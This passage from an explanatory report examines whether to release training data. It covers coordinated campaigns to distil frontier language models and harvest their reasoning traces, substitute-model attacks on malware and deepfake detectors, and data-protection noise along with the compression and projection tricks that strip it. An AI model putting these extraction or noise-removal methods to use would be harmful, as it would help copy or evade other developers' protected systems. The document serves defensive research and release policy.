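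OpenAI followed on September 30 with *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, about an attempt to obtain its models' reasoning traces, which it withholds from users. The Tribune reports 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on July 24 and 25, and a wider cluster of more than 15,000 users that OpenAI had shut out by July 28. OpenAI attributed a core part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but said it was unclear whether all the operators belonged to the same group. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* points out that the company didn't say how many of the attempts succeeded.

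### Replies and the strength of the evidence

China's government has rejected the accusations. Its embassy in Washington called the April memo "pure slander", PC Gamer reports, and an embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the September advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Moonshot had denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation, Tom's Hardware reports. But the agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

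Outsiders can't check most of this because the providers hold the traffic records that make up the evidence. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot. The agencies say only that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", and SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that they present no direct evidence of state direction.

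Some details in the advisory are hard to reconcile. The agencies say that DeepSeek used a list of American models to train its V3 and R1 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, and that R1 came out in early 2025. But the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The agencies may mean later versions of V3 and R1, but then the dates are wrong. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download and run, so Moonshot wouldn't have needed covert access to a service to use its answers.

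The claim about Claude Fable 5 also needs more support. Anthropic's September report mentions only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models, and according to Infobae, Zhipu was the laboratory that tried to copy some of Fable's capabilities and gave up. The agencies may have had other evidence about Moonshot, since Anthropic presented its report as a selection of cases.

A model's answers about its own identity are weaker evidence of covert harvesting. According to RTVI, researchers at Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences found signs of distillation in most Chinese models in early 2025, and Alibaba's Qwen wrongly called itself Claude in almost a third of their intensive tests. A model could also make this mistake because its developer trained it on a public collection that contains Claude's answers, or on web pages that quote them.

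Critics also say the complaint is unfair because the accusers built their own products on other people's work. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over more than seven million pirated books. Computer Weekly asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how the Chinese firms' conduct differed from their own use of others' material, and none replied before publication. The objection doesn't affect whether the harvesting took place.

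### The trade in conversation logs

Purchased conversation logs are a third source of model outputs, harder to classify than public collections or covert querying. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers have bought logs of conversations that other people had with American models through legitimate accounts. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of news coverage, lists buying users' transcripts from resellers among the practices Anthropic described.

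Like WildChat, conversation logs bought from a reseller come from many real users with ordinary purposes, so the provider has no unusual traffic to find. But WildChat's users agreed to publication, and anyone can inspect the dataset. A reseller may sell conversations without the users' knowledge, and neither the provider nor outside researchers can see what the buyer received.

Tom's Hardware gives no volumes or prices, so the size of the trade is unknown. The logs' value to a developer would depend partly on their contents. Logs of ordinary conversations contain final answers but usually not the full reasoning, which providers now often withhold or summarise. They would therefore be closer to the broad chat data that Gudibande and colleagues found to be of limited use than to the reasoning traces behind the results of 2025. Logs of long programming sessions might be more useful, since they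 record many intermediate steps even when the reasoning is hidden.

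## Restricting what is released

The publisher of a training dataset can choose what to include and who may download it, at least until the first release. A provider has less control over its users' conversations, because it can't take back those they have already published or sold.

### Added risk

A publisher considering a release needs to know how much it would add to what attackers could do anyway. In an invented example, attackers who have the news site's comments get 60% of their abusive comments past the filter, while attackers who don't have them get 45% past. The release therefore raises the attackers' success rate by 15 percentage points, which means 150 more abusive comments on the site for every 1,000 attempts. The publisher has to weigh that increase against the research and outside auditing that nobody could do without the data.

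A release can also change the number of attempts. If attackers make $N_1$ attempts after a release and succeed at rate $p_1$, and would otherwise have made $N_0$ attempts and succeeded at rate $p_0$, then

$$\text{added successes} = N_1p_1 - N_0p_0$$

Suppose the published comments attract new attackers and attempts rise from 1,000 to 1,500. The release then adds $900 - 450 = 450$ successes. But outside researchers might use the same comments to find weaknesses that the site can fix. If the fixes cut the success rate from 60% to 40% and attempts stay at 1,000, the site gets 50 fewer abusive comments than before the release.

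How much released training data helps an attacker depends on the attacker's goal. Adversarial examples made with DaST's substitute, which was trained without real data, fooled a CIFAR-10 model about as often as those made with a substitute trained on the model's own training images. Releasing those images would therefore not have measurably helped an attacker who could send many queries and read the scores. The images were more useful for copying a model. In Jagielski and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test with 250 queries, having the rest of the training images without labels raised the copy's accuracy by about 35 percentage points.

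### What each restriction denies the attacker

| Restriction | What the attacker loses | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| No release | Inputs, labels, definitions and splits | Query the model with other public data or generated inputs |
| Vetted access | An easy, anonymous download | Steal an account, find a leaked copy or use a model that an approved user has published |
| A sample only | Many examples of rare classes | Make adversarial examples, which often takes less data |
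| Inputs without labels | Ready-made labels for training without queries | Label the inputs by hand or by querying the model |
| Coarser labels | Distinctions within each coarse class | Attack across the coarse classes |
| Features instead of raw files | Files to submit to the product | Train on the features and test their own files |
| Hidden test set | A ready-made test of the substitute | Set aside part of the training data for testing |
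| Delayed release | Data from the same period as the current model | Train on older data |
| Public set separate from production data | Data overlap with the deployed model | Rely on transfer between similar datasets |

Sample size matters more for copying a model than for misleading it. Jagielski and colleagues' substitute lost about ten points of accuracy when trained on only a tenth of ImageNet, whereas a fifth of the digit images was enough for Demontis and colleagues to make adversarial examples that misled the target model.

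Delaying the release of training data protects a deployed model only if the model changes in the meantime. Yang and colleagues' copies of antivirus products performed almost as well after seven months, at least on easy-to-classify files, so withholding similar data for half a year might achieve little.

Further restrictions also may not make attacks less successful, because Richards and colleagues found that less class or data overlap sometimes made them more successful. A publisher could instead release the whole dataset in altered form.

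### Features, hashes and keys in the EMBER datasets

Publishers of malware data have used several of these restrictions, mostly for legal reasons. Anderson and Roth (2018) released features instead of programs in *EMBER* because copyright protects many harmless programs and VirusTotal forbids its customers from sharing the files they download. Live malware could also harm people who don't know how to handle it safely.

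EMBER's labels are also coarse. VirusTotal restricts publication of individual antivirus products' verdicts, so EMBER labels a file only as malicious or harmless, or leaves it unlabelled. An attacker can't learn from these labels how a particular product classified a file. But the dataset includes each file's hash, a short fingerprint that identifies it, and anyone with access to VirusTotal can use the hash to look up the products' verdicts.

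These restrictions limit researchers. Anderson and Roth acknowledge that people can't use the dataset alone to compare new features or to test models that read raw files. Harang and Rudd (2020), in *SOREL-20M*, add that the restrictions make it difficult to study adversarial examples that are working programs. Criminals are less likely to have these problems because they have their own malware and can run EMBER's feature code on it.

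EMBER2024 adds a form of controlled access, because downloading the original files requires a VirusTotal key. Joyce and colleagues don't vet users themselves. According to Anderson and Roth, large-scale downloads from VirusTotal required a paid subscription in 2018, so the price may be more of an obstacle than any check on the user's purpose.

The first EMBER dataset shows how much research a release can support. Joyce and colleagues count more than 600 citations from over 350 institutions. They briefly surveyed the citing papers, sorting them with GPT-4o's help, and found that 36.2% were about using machine learning for defence and 18.1% about attacking it. These shares don't measure criminal use, since researchers often publish attacks so that others can defend against them.

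### Why Sophos released SOREL-20M

In December 2020, the security companies Sophos and ReversingLabs released SOREL-20M, a dataset that contains ten trained models, 9.9 million complete malicious files, and features and labels for nearly 20 million Windows programs. The companies "disarmed" the malware by setting two fields in each file to zero, which stops it from running. They withheld the harmless files because of possible intellectual property claims.

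The announcement, Sophos AI's *Sophos-ReversingLabs (SOREL) 20 Million sample malware dataset* (2020), answers the question of whether attackers could use the data to cause harm. Sophos AI concedes that a skilled attacker might learn techniques from the files or build tools from them, but gives several reasons for thinking the risk small:

- Making a disarmed file run again takes knowledge, skill and time.
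- Attackers can get malware more easily and cheaply elsewhere.
- The malware had circulated for some time, so its operators have probably shut down the servers it would contact.
- Most antivirus products should already recognise the files, and the published hashes help the others to do so.

Sophos AI also expected defenders to gain more than attackers. Most researchers had tested their detectors on private data, so nobody could compare the results directly. A shared dataset would allow such comparisons, as ImageNet had done for image recognition.

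These reasons are convincing for the reuse of malware, but Sophos AI doesn't discuss substitute models. Disarming the files doesn't hinder someone who trains a substitute, because the features and labels are enough. The claim that attackers have easier sources is also weaker for substitute models. Sophos AI justifies the release partly by saying that large labelled collections are expensive and hard to obtain, which applies equally to attackers and researchers. Harang and Rudd say that commercial detectors are trained on tens to hundreds of millions of files, and SOREL-20M brings outsiders much closer to that scale than EMBER did.

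The age of the files makes them less useful for training a substitute. The publishers stopped collecting 20 months before the release, and a product trained on newer malware may respond differently from a substitute trained on these files.

Withholding the harmless files forced Yang and colleagues to collect their own, but it didn't prevent their attack on antivirus products.

### Restrictions in the Deepfake Detection Challenge

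Facebook released the data for its Deepfake Detection Challenge in stages. *The Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Preview Dataset* (Dolhansky, Howes and colleagues, 2019) describes a first sample of about 5,000 videos. Developers who wanted to enter the contest had to request access and accept its terms. The full dataset has 128,154 clips.

Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues released their dataset because making enough deepfakes to train a detector often costs too much (*The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset*, 2020). They filmed paid actors because people shown in many earlier datasets hadn't agreed to the use of their faces.

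During the contest, Facebook kept two test sets hidden, one with 4,000 clips and one with 10,000. Half of the larger set came from the internet, and Dolhansky and colleagues report that Facebook released only the other half, which used the actors' videos. Facebook hid the test sets to rank the entries fairly, but this also denied attackers a reliable way to measure how well a substitute model worked on real-world videos.

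The entries did much worse on videos from the internet than on the actors' clips. The researchers scored each entry by log loss, which is lower for better predictions and is about 0.69 for a model that gives every video a 50% probability of being fake. The winning entry scored 0.198 on the actors' clips and 0.661 on the internet videos. Log loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes, so the second score makes the entries look worse at telling fakes from real videos than they were. Even on the internet videos, the best models gave a random fake a higher score than a random real video 73.4% of the time.

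A company that keeps its production data separate from the public set can therefore expect a substitute trained only on the public set to be less accurate on real inputs. Honest users of the public data have the same disadvantage. The result measures accuracy, not how often adversarial examples made on such a substitute would mislead the company's detector.

When the contest ended, Meta AI, Facebook's research division, said shared datasets were key to faster progress and worked with the winners to release their code. VentureBeat's *Facebook detection challenge winners spot deepfakes with 82% accuracy* reports that Facebook intended to use the findings to improve its existing production detector. Attackers who studied the winning entries may therefore have also learned something about that detector.

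### Who should receive detection tools and data

For *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*, Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021) consulted ten people from the media, civil society and technology companies about who should have access to deepfake detectors. The dilemma is that a detector becomes easier to evade as more people gain access to it. Partnership on AI's *A Report on the Deepfake Detection Challenge* describes the same conflict, in which journalists and fact-checkers need better access to detection tools but people who make malicious fakes must not have them.

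Leibowicz and colleagues, who write mainly about detectors, argue that when researchers publish a detector's design without its trained weights, only people with the necessary skill, computing power and training data can rebuild it. Publishing the dataset as well would leave only skill and computing power as barriers.

They recommend an intermediate level of access. With too little sharing, fewer people would work on detection and most defenders would miss the latest advances. With too much, hobbyists could add detector-evading features to free video software, which propagandists and bullies would use. Keeping the best detectors unpublished would hinder these users, though it might not stop an intelligence agency, which could steal or rebuild the detectors.

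Leibowicz and colleagues propose giving the strongest detectors to a few trusted organisations. Civil society groups would vet journalists and other users for access to weaker versions, and would risk losing their own access if they vetted carelessly. Researchers already share some datasets privately, and Leibowicz and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for models.

Vetting users protects a dataset less well than it protects a detector hosted on its owner's servers. If someone steals a journalist's password, the detector's owner can notice unusual queries and close the account. A publisher can't recall a downloaded dataset, and may never learn that an approved user has passed it on. An approved user could also train a model on the restricted data and publish it, giving attackers a ready-made substitute.

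A restriction can also be temporary. Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020) describes a recommendation from Partnership on AI to publish research papers immediately but give a detector's code only to selected parties for the first 6 to 12 months, then publish it. This would give defenders a head start, though the recommendation covers code rather than training data.

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, also asks authors in its paper checklist whether they describe safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, such as language models and scraped datasets. It doesn't ask specifically whether a dataset would help someone copy or mislead a deployed model, so authors could easily overlook that risk.

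### The case for restriction

The argument for restriction starts from the claim that the data make attacks easier. The experiments with CIFAR-10 show that this can be true for copying a model but false for causing it to make errors, so a publisher needs evidence about the particular task.

Restriction must also keep the data away from people who would misuse them. It can probably stop casual attackers, but is less likely to stop those who can steal accounts or collect their own data.

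Withholding a dataset is justified only if the harm prevented exceeds the value of the lost research. This is hard to judge because nobody can count the studies researchers would have done with unpublished data. The research on EMBER suggests that the loss could be large when a field has few public datasets.

The strongest argument for restricting access is that a publisher can't retrieve copies of a dataset once people have downloaded it, but can open a restricted dataset later. This favours starting with vetted access when the added risk of open release is uncertain, provided that the publisher later reviews the decision.

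### The case for openness

Supporters of openness argue that security shouldn't depend on secrecy. When cryptographers design a cipher, they assume the enemy knows everything about it except the key. If the key leaks, its owner can replace it.

Leibowicz and colleagues object that fraud prevention has often depended on keeping methods secret for a time. A classifier also has no key to replace, so if its weaknesses come from patterns in the training data, the owner may have to retrain it on different data or change the training method. The principle is still a good reason to test a model as if attackers had its training data. Publication can still cause harm, because the test may find weaknesses that the owner can't fix.

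Defenders and outside auditors also need data. Vetted access can serve an established laboratory or an auditor with a clear task, but it tends to exclude students and newcomers. Joyce and colleagues report that teachers use EMBER at every level from high school to graduate school.

Finally, attackers have alternatives to released datasets, including data-free extraction. These alternatives work well for ordinary photographs and for malware, which criminals already have. They work much less well for patient records or a company's internal documents, so this argument against restricting releases is weakest for data of that kind.

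### When publication favours the attacker

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examine when published research helps attackers more than defenders. This depends partly on whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and whether defenders can use it to develop effective protection. Publishing a software flaw often favours defenders, because the maker can fix it and send the fix to users. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming that AI research works the same way.

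Attacks that a released dataset makes possible rarely have a simple fix. Correcting the model's answer to one adversarial example can leave many others that still work. Fenaux and colleagues found that robust training gives image classifiers broader protection. But improving the original model does not remove a copy that an attacker has already made.

Malware data meet several of the conditions that favour openness. Criminals have plenty of malware, many researchers use the public datasets, and antivirus companies update their products often. The main reservation is that attackers can replace individual files more easily than large labelled collections such as SOREL-20M.

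Restricting the release of training data makes more sense when outsiders can't collect similar inputs, few researchers would use the data and the owner rarely retrains the model. A hospital's model for judging pain from patients' faces might meet these conditions. The hospital usually couldn't release the patients' photographs openly anyway, for privacy reasons, but vetted researchers could still audit the model.

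### Evidence that restriction reduces attacks

Neither Sophos AI nor Leibowicz and colleagues measured how a release or a restriction changed the number of attacks. Sophos AI bases its argument on the other sources available to attackers, while Leibowicz and colleagues draw on their workshops and on experience in fields such as fraud prevention. Their reasoning can guide a decision, but it can't establish that restriction has made any deployed model safer.

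Leibowicz and colleagues cite governments' attempts to limit the spread of strong encryption software as a sign that legal controls on access to detectors are unlikely to succeed. This precedent is less relevant to a publisher who decides not to release a dataset, because no copies are in circulation.

Real attacks would be hard to count because an attacker who trains a substitute offline may leave no trace until using it. But before releasing a dataset, its owner can estimate the added risk by training one substitute with the dataset and another with only what is already public, then comparing how many adversarial examples made on each mislead the deployed model. Testing several architectures and repeating the training would show whether a difference, such as 60% against 45%, is larger than the normal variation between substitutes.

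## Perturbing or marking the released data

A publisher can alter a whole dataset before release instead of withholding part of it. But publishers release data so that people can train on it, and a change that spoils training for an attacker also spoils it for students, auditors and researchers, unless they have a clean copy or a key that undoes the change. Researchers developed most of these methods for people who post photos online and don't want anyone to train models on those photos.

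Suppose the news site adds two spaces to the end of every abusive comment before publishing the collection. A substitute can then label the training comments perfectly by detecting the spaces, so it learns little about the words. New comments don't have the extra spaces, so the substitute fails on them. But an attacker can recover the original data by stripping the spaces.

### Error-minimising noise

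Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, hid a shortcut of this kind in images. An ordinary adversarial example raises a model's loss, whereas their noise lowers it. With $g_\theta$ as the model, $x_i$ as the images and $y_i$ as their labels, the publisher solves

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \min_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(g_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

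The publisher alternates between updating the model's weights $\theta$ and the noise $\delta_i$, minimising the same loss each time. It trains the model for a few steps, adjusts the noise by projected gradient descent with the sign reversed, and repeats this until the model makes almost no errors. The limit $\varepsilon$ on the noise was 8 of 255 brightness levels, a change people can hardly see.

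A model learns from an example in proportion to its error on that example. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient for the correct class's raw score is $p-1$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that class. If adding noise to an image raises $p$ from 0.25 to 0.99, the gradient shrinks from −0.75 to −0.01, and the image has about 1/75 as much influence on the weights. The publisher can also add the same pattern to every image of a class, so that the model can link the pattern directly to the label.

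*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) offers a related explanation. After a model has trained on protected images for a few rounds, the gradients from those images are nearly at right angles to the gradients from clean images, so a training step that improves the model on protected images barely improves it on clean ones.

Huang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on protected images and tested it on clean ones:

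| Dataset | Trained on original images | Separate noise for each image | One pattern per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 96% | 8.2% | 9.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 19.9% | 16.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71% | 14.8% | 4.0% |

The noise also worked on other architectures, although the researchers had computed it with a ResNet-18.

Protection fails if the attacker has enough clean data. Huang and colleagues added separate noise to each image in 80% of CIFAR-10 and left the rest clean. A model trained on the mixture reached 86.85% accuracy, compared with 84.30% for a model trained on only the clean 20%. The protected images contributed little, but the attacker didn't need them. A publisher who has already released an unprotected sample of that size gains little by protecting the rest.

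### When the attacker relabels the data

The noise ties each image to a label, so an attacker who uses different labels can weaken it. *Unlearnable Clusters* (2023) tested this with noise computed for labels predicted by an ImageNet model. A ResNet-18 trained on clean images of 37 cat and dog breeds reached 62.31% accuracy. One trained on the breed labels and images with any of five earlier kinds of noise still reached 51% to 55%.

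The study's own method ignores labels. It uses an existing model to sort the images into ten groups by similarity, then computes one noise pattern per group. The noise moves the group's images towards the centre of a different group in that model's internal representation. This cut accuracy on the breeds to 12.21%, or 4.69% when the existing model was CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned pictures. Accuracy also stayed close to random guessing when the researchers merged the breeds into as few as five classes.

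The protection was less complete in other tests. With the CLIP version, a model trained on protected images from 100 ImageNet classes still reached 39.78% accuracy, compared with 77.76% when trained on clean images. The noise limit was 16 brightness levels, twice the limit Huang and colleagues used. The researchers also uploaded protected photographs of cars to two commercial training services. Accuracy fell from 48.45% to 22.47% on Microsoft Azure and from 83.74% to 11.49% on Baidu's PaddlePaddle.

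The study tested the noise against four common ways of altering training images. Smoothing was the most effective and restored accuracy to 24.26%. These tests don't show whether the noise would survive stronger methods designed to remove it.

### What the provable version guarantees

Tests on a few models can't rule out that another model would learn more from the protected images. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, calculate an upper limit on accuracy for a defined set of models. They train a model on these images, make 1,000 copies with random changes to its weights, and measure the copies' accuracy on clean images. The limit is a value near the top of these accuracies.

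Let $\hat\theta$ be the trained model's weights. The guarantee covers weights drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, whose centre lies within distance $\eta$ of $\hat\theta$. For the limit to hold with probability $q$, the publisher has to read it off at the quantile

$$\bar q = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(q) + \eta/\sigma\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $q = 0.9$, $\sigma = 0.8$ and $\eta = 1$, this gives 0.994, so only about six of the 1,000 copies may exceed the limit. Wang and colleagues add a margin for sampling error. For CIFAR-10 the certified limit was 13.72%.

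The 90% refers to weights drawn at random, but an attacker searches for weights that work well. Wang and colleagues tried such a search by training models further on a fifth of the original images while allowing only small changes to the weights. The accuracy of the model used for the certificate rose only to 12.98%, while the accuracy of a model trained in the ordinary way on the same protected images rose from 11.62% to 72.37%. The guarantee also doesn't cover a different architecture, or an attacker who cleans the images before training and so ends up with weights outside the certified set.

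In Huang and colleagues' test, a model trained from scratch on a fifth of the clean images was more than 72.37% accurate, so that figure does not show that much could be learned from the protected images.

Wang and colleagues also certified a protected set of film reviews labelled positive or negative. The certified limit was 61% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. This suggests the certificate can extend to text such as the news site's comments, though it does not show how easily an attacker could undo the changes to the text.

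### Removing the noise

Robust training was an early countermeasure. Huang and colleagues found that it restored accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 79%. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) explains why. The noise makes the loss small at the protected image, but robust training looks for nearby images where the loss is large, so the model again has errors to learn from. The paper's answer is to minimise the loss at the worst nearby image:

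$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \min_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert \le \varepsilon}\; \max_{\lVert\rho_i\rVert \le r} \ell\big(g_\theta(x_i+\delta_i+\rho_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the change that robust training makes and $r$ is its limit. According to *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026), this type of noise works only while $r$ is less than half $\varepsilon$. An attacker can choose a larger $r$.

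Robust training also has drawbacks for the attacker. In a test of another protection method, *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports 74.5% accuracy after robust training, 21.5 points less than with the original images, and calls the resulting model largely unusable. That may be true of a product, but a substitute used to prepare adversarial examples can be much less accurate and still be useful. A more serious drawback for this attacker is that robust training may weaken the attack itself. Fenaux and colleagues found that robustly trained substitutes did far less damage to undefended models, although Awad and colleagues found the opposite.

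Compression avoids this problem. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (Liu, Zhao and Larson, 2023) showed that saving the images as JPEG files, which anyone can do with ordinary image software, removes much of the protective noise. JPEG discards fine detail that people barely notice, and small noise consists largely of such detail. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* reports recovery rates above 80% for every kind of noise it tested, including its own. *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) compared JPEG with robust training and three ways of altering training images, and found that JPEG worked best.

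Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, use the shortcut to find the noise. They train a simple linear classifier on the protected images. Since it picks up the easiest clues, its weights $W$ mostly describe the noise. The attacker then removes those directions from every image:

$$X_r = X - QQ^{\top}X$$

The columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space as the columns of $W$, and $X$ holds the images. In the news site example, the linear classifier would put most of its weight on the extra spaces, and the attacker would delete them.

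The projection works best when a linear classifier can tell the classes apart from the noise alone. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021) showed that artificial noise with this property is enough to spoil training. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that autoregressive noise, in which each pixel's value follows from its neighbours by a fixed rule, is much harder for a linear classifier to separate. The classifier identified the class of only 39.58% of these noise patterns, compared with 100% for Huang and colleagues' noise. The projection is therefore weaker against autoregressive noise, as *Nonlinear Transformations Against Unlearnable Datasets* (2024) notes.

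### What a failed model has still learned

A model with low accuracy may have learned useful features but combined them badly. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by training networks on protected images, then retraining only the last layer on 5,000 clean images. A network with random weights reached 35.97% accuracy after the same last-layer retraining. Networks trained on images with one type of adversarial noise reached 69.99%, and those trained on images with autoregressive noise reached 58.73%.

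Huang and colleagues' noise held up better, at 39.56% with separate noise for each image and 34.09% with one pattern per class. These are the best results from any stage of training, and an attacker without clean test images to identify that stage might do worse.

The usual measure of protection, accuracy on clean images, is also a poor guide to whether a model's adversarial examples will work. DaST's CIFAR-10 substitute was inaccurate, but its adversarial examples were still effective. However, that substitute had learned from the deployed model's outputs. A model trained on protected images may have gradients that mostly follow the noise, so its adversarial examples might transfer poorly. A publisher worried about evasion would have to test this directly.

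### The contest in 2025 and 2026

Attackers now often start from a pre-trained network, which already recognises shapes and textures and so relies less on the shortcut. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 that had been pre-trained on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, it reached 61.82% accuracy when trained on images with Huang and colleagues' noise, compared with 84.10% when trained on clean images. On CIFAR-100, the noise had almost no effect, and accuracy was 55.53% with it and 55.73% without it.

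Li and colleagues responded with BAIT, which computes noise for each class that makes a pre-trained model classify images of other classes as that class. To do this, the noise has to override what the model learned in pre-training. BAIT lowered accuracy to 14.40% on CIFAR-10 and 20.77% on CIFAR-100, where random guessing would give 1%.

*Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2026) traces how countermeasures moved from robust training to projection, image reconstruction and diffusion models, which clean an image by adding noise and then removing it. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) tested its method, FUSE, against three countermeasures made for this kind of perturbation. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 after the attacker applies each one.

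| Protection | Reconstruction (D-VAE) | Detection and cleaning (AN-SDA) | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.29% | 92.76% | 90.16% |
| Huang and colleagues' noise | 91.42% | 88.01% | 65.17% |
| Autoregressive noise | 91.77% | 80.20% | 13.03% |
| FUSE | 12.23% | 25.07% | 10.50% |

For the older types of noise, training on reconstructed data brings accuracy within two points of training on clean data. In 2023, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues still thought that no method could fully restore accuracy.

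FUSE resists all three countermeasures, but they predate it. The noise in *Robust Unlearnable Examples* also resisted the best-known countermeasure when the paper appeared, but Sandoval-Segura and colleagues overcame the noise the following year by changing the settings of robust training. A fair test of FUSE would need countermeasures designed against it.

### Why later fixes come too late

A publisher can improve the noise in the next release, but not in copies that people have already downloaded. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) describe this as a game in which the person protecting the data has to move first. The trainer can keep the old files and try every method invented later, and only one has to work.

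Researchers tested two tools that alter photos of faces before people post them. Fawkes was released in July 2020 and had been downloaded more than 500,000 times by April 2021, but it no longer worked against MagFace, a recognition model released in March 2021. LowKey came out in January 2021, the same month as CLIP, and failed against a version of CLIP that the researchers had adapted to faces. In these tests, whoever trained the recognition model didn't need to know that the photos had been altered.

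A trainer who knows about the protection can act sooner. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran public photos of celebrities through the protection tools and trained a model to treat the altered and original versions alike. The model then recognised other people despite their altered photos. The researchers could also detect altered photos almost perfectly, so a trainer could leave them out. A publisher who releases its protection software would let attackers do the same.

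The argument is strongest for data that stay useful for a long time. Faces change slowly, so a photo from 2020 can still be used to train a recognition model years later. Malware changes faster, so two years of protection might cover most of the time that a malware dataset is useful to an attacker. But malware features often have exact meanings, such as whether a program imports a function, which leaves less room for invisible noise.

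### Keys for permitted users

Wang and colleagues suggest giving legitimate users the noise added to a dataset so that they can subtract it. In principle, this protects the data while still allowing research on it. If each class has one noise pattern, users need only ten small images to remove the noise from CIFAR-10.

Such a key is easy to leak and hard to replace. If every image in a class has the same noise pattern, anyone who finds the original of one protected image can subtract it from the protected version to recover the pattern for the whole class, except at pixels that had reached full black or white. Using separate noise for each image prevents this but makes the key about as large as the dataset. The publisher also has to decide who gets the key, which brings back the problems of vetted access. Encrypting the files would keep out people without a key more reliably, so noise has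 an advantage only if those people still need to look at the images.

### Private synthetic data

A publisher can also release artificial records with similar statistics to the real ones. If the method that generates them satisfies differential privacy, the release reveals little about any individual record. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let $M$ be the method. For every set $S$ of possible outputs, differential privacy requires

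$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a privacy parameter, not the limit on pixel changes. Many practical methods add a small probability to the right-hand side. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular comment was in the news site's collection. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the release can raise this to at most $e/(1+e) \approx 73\%$.

The guarantee also covers anything people later compute from the release, including a substitute's weights, so the substitute can't reveal much about any one comment either. But the definition doesn't prevent the substitute from classifying comments well.

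For example, suppose an insult appears in 400 abusive comments and 20 acceptable ones. Adding or removing a comment changes one of these counts by 1. To satisfy the definition for these two counts with $\varepsilon = 1$, the publisher can add random noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 to each, and might release 401 and 19. The noise makes it hard to tell whether a given comment was included, but in the released counts, about 95% of comments containing the insult are still abusive. A substitute model trained on synthetic comments generated from these counts would therefore still learn to associate the insult with abuse.

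A full synthetic dataset has to preserve many patterns, and each one uses up part of the privacy budget. Preserving more patterns therefore requires more noise, which first erases those found in only a few comments. Rare classes would then be harder to learn for both attackers and researchers.

Protection also weakens for groups of records. If one person wrote 100 comments, the factor for removing all of them is $e^{100\varepsilon}$, which is too large to be a useful limit unless $\varepsilon$ is very small. The publisher can instead treat everything one person wrote as a single record, but this requires more noise. Either way, the guarantee covers individual people or records, not the patterns across the whole collection on which the deployed model's behaviour depends.

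Synthetic data can be good enough for an attacker even when they are not carefully matched to the originals, as Shi and colleagues showed with generated pictures. Their generator was not differentially private, and a private one would probably do worse. Releasing only synthetic data keeps the exact training inputs from the attacker. It may also remove some of the fragile patterns that help adversarial examples transfer, but a publisher would have to measure this for the generator it uses.

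### Radioactive data

Marking the data leaves it usable and helps the publisher find out later who trained on it. In *Radioactive Data*, Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020) altered images slightly so that a model trained on them would carry a statistical trace.

For each class, the publisher picks a secret random direction $u$ in the space of features that a neural network computes from images. They then change some of the class's images to shift their features along $u$. A model trained on these images learns to treat a shift along $u$ as a sign of the class, so its weights $w$ for that class point slightly towards $u$. To test a suspect model, the publisher aligns the model's feature space with their own and computes the cosine of the angle between $u$ and $w$.

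If the model was not trained on the marked images, $u$ is a random direction relative to the model. The cosine then averages 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$ in $d$ dimensions. For 512 features, the standard deviation is 0.044, and a cosine of 0.2 or more would occur by chance fewer than three times in a million. The publisher combines the results for all the classes into one probability.

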